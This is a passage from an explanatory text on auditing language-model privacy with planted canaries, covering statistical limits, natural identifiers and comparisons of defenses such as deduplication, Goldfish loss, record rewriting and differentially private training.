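A leak rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 leaks among a million records. The result can't rule out that many, but it isn't evidence for them either, and the true number could be zero. Lowering the upper limit to ten leaks per million records would take about 300,000 canaries, enough to change the training data considerably.

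The limit applies only to records that are exchangeable with the canaries, meaning that if the two were mixed and unlabeled, no one could tell them apart by anything that affects leakage. Suppose 2% of the clinic's records are messages that staff quoted many times, and half of these leak. That is 10,000 leaks in a million records, ten times the supposed limit. If the clinic planted each canary only once, its test could still find no leaks.

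A representative sample would include about 60 quoted canaries. If none of them leaked, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate for quoted messages would be 4.9%, or nearly 1,000 of the 20,000. The clinic's evidence about quoted messages, the group at greatest risk, can therefore be poor even when its evidence about the records as a whole is good.

The formula also assumes that canaries leak independently of one another. Suppose the clinic generated its 3,000 canaries from 30 templates, 100 from each, and the canaries from each template either all leak or none do. The test would then have only 30 independent trials, and the limit would be 9.5%. Real canaries are unlikely to be that closely linked, but those in *Unmasking the Secret Code* clearly affected one another's exposure, so 3,000 canaries in one model can provide less information than 3,000 independent trials.

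The calculation also counts only leaks that the tester's attack can find. The limit rises to 0.2% for a better attack that would extract twice as many records, and to 1% for one that would extract ten times as many.

Adding canaries of the same design does little to strengthen the worst-case argument. Three thousand such strings give a precise estimate of that design's leak rate, but they don't make it more likely that the design is the worst case.

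### Four hard cases

A phone number might appear on forty web pages in several formats. Canaries with one copy would understate the model's exposure to it. If the pages overlapped about as much as the paraphrases in the near-copy experiment, they would amount to between 6 and 14 exact copies of any one page. This estimate is rough, and could be too low, because the measure covers 100 tokens while the number itself is on every page. But some formats may split the digits into different tokens, which would weaken the repetition.

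A canary with forty exact copies may understate the risk to a real person whose number appears on forty different pages. The developer's cleaning software might delete 39 of the copies before training and leave the real pages untouched. Even if all the copies survived, the model might learn the link between name and number less well from them than from forty different pages. A better canary would be an invented person's number on forty different invented pages. The tester would then try to extract the number with both text completion and questions.

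When a diagnosis appears in only one forum post, the lack of repetition supports the worst-case argument. If an attacker who can see token probabilities can't detect strange canaries planted once, an ordinary post that appeared once probably can't be extracted either. The tester has to check that the post appeared only once, since other users may have quoted it or other sites copied it. A sample argument based on random codes is much weaker, because a diagnosis is a familiar word with few plausible alternatives.

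A **password in an email thread** is the closest of the four to an ordinary canary, if a computer generated it at random. But its copies are hard to count. Email programs often put a mark at the start of each quoted line, which is much like inserting an extra token after every 20 tokens. In the near-copy experiment, those insertions barely reduced memorization. Twenty saved replies that each quote the password could therefore have almost the same effect as 20 exact copies.

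If the developer joins the whole thread into one document, repeating the password probably has a much smaller effect, because after the first mention the model can copy it from earlier in the document. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, visible codes left little trace. The tester should plant an invented thread and process it like the real ones. The sample argument would then be fairly strong for random passwords in similar threads.

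The last example is a **redacted but unique medical history**. The clinic has removed the patient's name, but only one person in town has had that combination of operations, illnesses and drugs. Software that removes identifiers may leave these details in place. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, such software replaced names and addresses but left the invented drug names.

A canary with a random code at the end doesn't represent this risk, because here the secret is the combination. A relative who knows about two of the operations might prompt the model with them and get it to reveal a third. The clinic could plant invented histories in the training data, prompt the model with half of each one, and check whether it gives the correct remainder a higher probability than the remainders of control histories. Even then, neither argument would be strong, since histories differ so much and no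 one knows which invented history would be easiest to memorize. A differential privacy guarantee would cover the real history, within its limits, without requiring a similar canary.

### More realistic canaries and natural identifiers

*Hubble* narrows the gap between canaries and real records by planting realistic text. The researchers used invented biographies and real European Court of Human Rights cases, which contain details about real people. They searched the rest of the training data for matches and removed 7,540 documents so that the number of copies of each planted text would be accurate. They also trained otherwise similar models without the planted texts to show what a model can guess about text it hasn't seen.

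The experiment is only partly realistic. The biographies follow a template, and repeated texts were exact copies except in the models trained on paraphrases. The largest training set had 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. The researchers also describe their basic tests as lower bounds on memorization.

A different approach uses random strings that are already in the training data. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, collected strings such as file hashes (fixed-length codes computed from a file's contents), shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Each type has a known format, so an auditor can generate any number of alternatives that were equally likely to occur. The real string serves as the canary, and the generated strings serve as the candidates that weren't selected.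 The auditor doesn't have to plant anything or retrain the model.

Real strings in training data, such as hashes, have natural repetition, timing and surroundings that testers find hard to imitate. For Pythia-12B, the loss score separated real strings from generated ones with an AUC of 0.72 in the GitHub part of its training data. For GitHub strings outside the training data, the AUC was 0.51, which suggests that the generated strings were fair alternatives. The GitHub result may be high because software projects often copy files containing the same hashes. On StackExchange, the AUC was 0.50, and for OLMo 7B no attack exceeded 0.52 on any part of its training data.

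Rossi and colleagues had more success testing strings in groups. They combined several membership scores for 100 strings at a time and correctly identified every training collection they tested, without flagging any the models hadn't seen. The method requires generated strings that match the format exactly. When the researchers generated strings with the wrong capitalization or length, the test also flagged unseen data.

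Natural identifiers can also support a differential privacy audit. If the auditor has to pick the real string out of $c$ candidates, and $\delta$ is zero, the guarantee limits the chance of a correct choice to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{c-1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 2, an attacker has at most an 88% chance of picking the training record from two candidates and a 19% chance from 32, so a correct choice among 32 is much stronger evidence of leakage. Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B for 20 passes on 197 identifiers with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 10. The average lower bound on $\varepsilon$ was 0.11 with two candidates and 1.83 with 32.

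But models retain some kinds of random strings better than others. In another fine-tuning experiment, the researchers planted 100 canaries of each of several types and ran the group test. Random letters gave the strongest evidence of training, followed by natural identifiers, ordinary text and random hexadecimal strings (digits 0 to 9 and letters a to f). The hexadecimal strings were as long as the random-letter strings. An auditor therefore can't assume that a leak rate for hashes applies to passwords, let alone to medical histories.

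Dana's clinic might have natural identifiers of its own. If its software assigns patient numbers at random, the clinic could rank each real number against unused ones, in the letters where the model saw it. The numbers would have the same repetition and timing as the clinic's real data. This wouldn't work if the clinic assigned numbers in order, because a model could then infer part of a number from the date. Even if the test found no sign that the model had memorized patient numbers, the model might still have memorized the diagnoses beside them.

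## Using canaries to compare privacy defenses

Dana's clinic can use canaries to choose between two ways of training, even if it cannot turn a canary score into a leak rate for its patients. Suppose half of its canaries leak after ordinary fine-tuning, and 5% leak when the clinic adds a defense. The clinic can compare these figures even if neither is accurate for real letters, because both tests use the same canaries, data and attack. If canaries are easier to extract than letters, that inflates both figures.

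The comparison also assumes that the defense treats canaries and real records alike. A defense that works mainly by detecting a feature unique to the canaries could cut their leak rate tenfold without protecting Dana.

### Five defenses on the same patient records

Zhao and colleagues used canaries to compare privacy defenses in October 2026. They generated 5,000 records with Synthea, a program that invents realistic patients. Each of their 100 canaries combines the medical details from one record with a new identity and a made-up drug name. The canaries are split into five groups of 20, and each canary appears 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times depending on its group, so canaries make up almost a third of the 7,340 training records. The researchers fine-tuned LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, with two passes over the data.

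The table shows how highly each model ranked the planted drug names against 6,300 unused ones. The first figure is the mean exposure, which has a maximum of 12.62 and would average about 1.44 by chance. The figure in brackets is the share of planted names that ranked first.

| Training method | What it changes | Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | The model never trains on the records | 1.49 (0%) | 1.39 (0%) |
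| Direct fine-tuning | Nothing | 12.22 (86%) | 10.98 (73%) |
| Identifier removal | Software replaces names, addresses and similar details with placeholders | 12.16 (87%) | 10.76 (68%) |
| Goldfish loss | The training loss skips about a quarter of the tokens | 10.38 (53%) | 8.90 (37%) |
| Rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | A model paraphrases each record, with instructions to keep every medical fact | 7.85 (30%) | 4.91 (7%) |
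| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | The same, with a stronger model | 6.86 (12%) | 4.46 (4%) |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | The model also replaces rare details with plausible invented ones | 6.94 (24%) | 4.03 (6%) |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | The same, with a stronger model | 2.21 (5%) | 1.71 (1%) |
| Differentially private training, ε = 8 | DP-SGD limits each record's effect and adds noise | 1.74 (0%) | 1.56 (0%) |

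Each result comes from a single training run, so small gaps such as 86% against 87% mean nothing.

Zhao and colleagues measured capability by testing how well each model predicted unseen records and the last medication in a record. Direct fine-tuning ranked highest, and Goldfish also ranked high. Differentially private training ranked below most of the other methods. Privacy-aware rewriting did only slightly worse than direct fine-tuning on both measures, and ranked above plain rewriting in privacy and capability.

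These capability measures can't show whether the model learned correct medicine. In one example, GPT-5.5's privacy-aware version of a record replaced a heart bypass with a less invasive procedure, and Qwen's version turned a normal pregnancy into an ectopic one. A clinic that wants a model to help with treatment would need to test for errors like these.

The chance of generating a drug name varied even more than its exposure. Given the record up to the name, the directly fine-tuned Qwen model had a 16% chance of producing a name it had seen in one copy and a 99% chance with 64 copies. For GPT-OSS-20B, the chance rose from about 1 in 37,000 to 69%. After plain rewriting by GPT-5.5, the chance was at most about 1 in 1,000, and after differentially private training it stayed below 1 in 100 billion for every number of copies.

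### Why the drug names survived

The identifier-removal software worked roughly as its makers intended. In one record, it replaced the patient's name, address and social security number but left her date of birth, illnesses and medications, including the invented drug. The software doesn't look for drug names. The model therefore trained on the invented name as often as before, in almost the same context.

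Someone with a redacted copy of a record could fill in the drug just as easily as if the clinic had used no defense. Someone who knows only the patient's name should find it harder, because the training data no longer link the name to the drug. But in Zhao and colleagues' question test, which supplies the patient's name and the drug's first letter, models trained on the cleaned records generally named the right drug about as often as the directly fine-tuned ones. If the software removed the name from every copy, the models can't have learned the link. They may instead favor a familiar invented drug with the right first letter, whoever the patient is. Asking the same question about a patient who was never in the data would show whether they do.

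Goldfish failed for a different reason. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to stop models from reciting long passages. Goldfish skips some tokens in training, so the model has to guess them, and one wrong guess usually ends the recitation. In the paper's example, a model that gives every token a probability of 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens 77% of the time. If it has to guess every third token, with a 0.95 chance of getting each one right, that drops to 1%. For 16 tokens, however, the rate only drops from 98% to 75%.

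Drug names are even shorter, so Goldfish often skips none of their tokens. When it skips a quarter of all tokens, the chance that it skips none in a name is 42% for a three-token name and 32% for a four-token name. Goldfish's choice of tokens depends on the text just before them, so it skips the same ones in every identical copy. Extra copies therefore help the model memorize names with no skipped tokens but add little for the others. This may be why the average chance that Qwen generated a name leveled off at 30% to 40% under Goldfish.

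### What rewriting can't promise

Differential privacy limits the effect of any record, whatever it contains. Rewriting sets no such limit, because the rewriter works from one real record at a time and can carry over anything it fails to notice. Zhao and colleagues state that their rewriting methods have no formal guarantee.

More copies also make the rewriter more likely to miss at least one. If it misses a drug name in 1% of copies and handles each copy independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one of a canary's 64 copies gets through. Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.5's privacy-aware rewrites. At 16 copies, Qwen had a 0.5% chance of generating one of the drug names, while the next most likely name had a chance of about 1 in 100 billion.

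A bigger worry is that this defense is especially likely to remove the canaries. The rewriter is told to replace details rare enough to identify a patient and to leave common clinical information unchanged. The test measured only whether the name of a nonexistent drug leaked, and that is about as rare as a detail can be. Dana's HIV diagnosis is common clinical information, so a rewriter that followed the instruction would probably keep it. It would change her name, which helps a lot, but in the published example GPT-5.5 also kept most of a long list of conditions and life events that a relative might recognize.

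Stronger rewriters generally protected the drug names better. Zhao and colleagues also had a language model score the rewritten records for privacy and quality before training. The privacy scores correlated strongly (0.89) with how well the names stayed secret after training. The quality scores correlated negatively (−0.64) with measured capability, so they could not replace a capability test.

The guarantee for the differentially private models is weaker than their results suggest. An ε of 8 allows almost perfect identification of a single record, and for 64 copies the combined ε limit is 512, which is too high to rule anything out. The low exposures are still good evidence about these canaries and this attack, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that other records would have similarly low exposures.

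### Filters that catch the canary and miss the patient

Deduplication, one of the older defenses, removes repeated text before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a text with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a text with one. They also drew a million samples from each of two models. The model trained on an ordinary web dataset reproduced about 1.4 million distinct 400-character passages from its training data, while the model trained on a deduplicated version reproduced about 68,000. A reference-model attack could still pick out the training text that the deduplicated model reproduced, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the other model.

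The filter in that experiment deleted only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, and Kandpal and colleagues described near-copies as an open problem. A canary test could easily hide this weakness. In Shilov and colleagues' 2024 experiment, an attack on 100-token canaries had an AUC of 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with one. A filter that reduced ten copies to one would therefore seem to remove most of the leak. Ten versions that differed in four tokens had an AUC of 0.87, and if the changes are evenly spaced, the filter will rarely find a 50-token match to delete. The clinic could approve the filter because it worked on exact canaries, while letters that staff had copied with small edits leaked almost as much as before.

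Deduplication also can't help with a secret that appears only once. According to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), deduplication is "not sufficient" to remove bank passwords or medical records.

Goldfish has a similar weakness. If two versions of a passage differ just before a given token, the loss may skip that token in one version and train on it in the other. Hans and colleagues point out that the model could eventually learn the whole passage this way. The defense nevertheless looks strong on planted book passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained normally reproduced most of them almost perfectly after 128 exposures, scoring above 0.95 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, while the Goldfish version stayed below 0.4. The *Apertus* developers also used Goldfish and found little word-for-word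 recall in test models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, although recall rose slightly in the largest model at the highest numbers of copies.

A filter for number formats can also pass a canary test simply because the canaries use the format it deletes. Suppose the clinic deletes every string shaped like a social security number, then tests the filter with canaries that read "My social security number is" followed by nine digits in the usual format. The filter deletes every canary's secret, so exposure falls to the level expected by chance. But a number that a nurse typed with odd spacing stays in the data, and so does every diagnosis. If Zhao and colleagues had planted social security numbers instead of drug names, identifier removal would probably have looked like one of the best defenses in their table.

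Testers can look for this problem by planting secrets of several kinds. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of models for computer security teams, uses 20 invented network identifiers. Some come from address ranges reserved for documentation, and others resemble the addresses and computer names of a real internal network. In one experiment, the canaries pass through the anonymization software like any other record, and the testers keep the originals so they can attack both the originals and their replacements.

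Unusual canaries can also exaggerate the benefit of releasing synthetic data instead of the model. In Meeus and colleagues' movie-review experiment, the AUC for high-perplexity canaries fell from 0.999 for an attack on the model to 0.620 for an attack on the synthetic reviews. This drop was more than twice as large as the drop for ordinary reviews.

### Why averages flatter a defense

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that most tests of defenses overlook the people with the least privacy because they average results over everyone in the training data. They imagine a "name and shame" defense that publishes whether one person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With a million records, an attack would barely beat guessing on average, even though that person has no privacy. The true-positive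 rate at a low false-positive rate has the same problem because it is also an average over everyone.

Real models can come close to this extreme. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the same 50,000 pictures, to measure each picture's risk separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the LiRA attack detected 4% of members overall, but it detected the most vulnerable picture in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The pictures most at risk were mislabeled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

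Few developers can train 20,000 models, so the researchers propose canaries that imitate the most vulnerable records. Testing 500 deliberately mislabeled pictures on 64 models gave nearly the same result as the single most vulnerable picture. The 500 most vulnerable real pictures would have given only 63%, because vulnerability falls quickly after the first few.

Re-testing five defenses this way revealed leaks between 2 and more than 50 times as large as estimates based on averages, and it changed the defenses' ranking. One defense, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, had looked like one of the most private, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries, the second-worst result.

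Which canary worked best depended on the defense. Another method, SELENA, trains several models on different parts of the data. It then trains a final model on their predictions, using for each picture only those from models that hadn't trained on it. Its designers proved that this leaks nothing if the final model learns from that picture alone, but they considered near-copies unlikely. Aerni and colleagues detected 13.8% of mislabeled canaries under SELENA, and 52.7% when each canary had a duplicate that was in the data half the time.

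The study by Zhao and colleagues has a milder version of the averaging problem. On Qwen, five of the 100 drug names ranked first after GPT-5.5's privacy-aware rewriting and none did after differentially private training, yet mean exposure looked similar, at 2.21 and 1.74. Without those five names, the mean for rewriting would be about 1.66. Rewriting therefore left five patients in a hundred with almost no protection, while the rest were protected about as well as if the model had never seen their records. Private training may also leave some patients exposed, since finding none in 100 is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

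Averages still matter to a clinic that wants to know how many patients a leak would affect. Aerni and colleagues accept that testers can reasonably choose different points between the average and the worst case, but want them to state their choice.

### A fair attack and a fair baseline

Using the same attack on every defense can distort a comparison. Aerni and colleagues tested a defense that hides the model's confidence. The usual attack, which relies on confidence, identified only 2.1% of members, while an attack that used only the predicted labels identified almost three times as many. A tester should therefore use the strongest attack available against each defense, while keeping the limits on the attacker's access and knowledge the same.

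Zhao and colleagues prompted every model with the original record, even the models trained on rewritten records. Plain rewriting usually kept the drug name but changed the words around it, so part of its apparent protection may come from the prompt no longer matching the training text. An attacker who paraphrased the record first might recover more.

A comparison also depends on its baseline, and researchers often compare a new defense with a differentially private model too noisy to be useful. Aerni and colleagues instead reduced the noise until the private classifier was 91% accurate. Its ε was above 100 million, so the formal guarantee was worthless, yet other defenses with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. They tested only one dataset of small images, so the result may not carry over to language models. Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy sometimes reduced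 leakage more than other methods in fine-tuned language models, but it was unstable and sensitive to settings, and it often reduced performance. They got more consistent results from methods applied after fine-tuning, such as preference training and unlearning.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare defenses for fine-tuned language models by plotting each one's loss on unseen text against its worst result on four measures of memorization. A defense that stops only one attack is therefore less likely to look good. However, each measure still combines results from many sensitive passages, so it could hide a few that are badly exposed. They evaluate their differentially private models the same way and don't claim a privacy guarantee for them.

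The comparison on patient records doesn't show whether rewriting the records or differentially private training leaks less when the models are equally capable. The differentially private models leaked least but were also among the least capable, and the loosest privacy setting that Zhao and colleagues list is an ε of 64. A clinic that prefers rewriting because it preserves capability should first reduce the noise in private training until both models predict unseen records equally well, and then compare how many canaries each one leaks.
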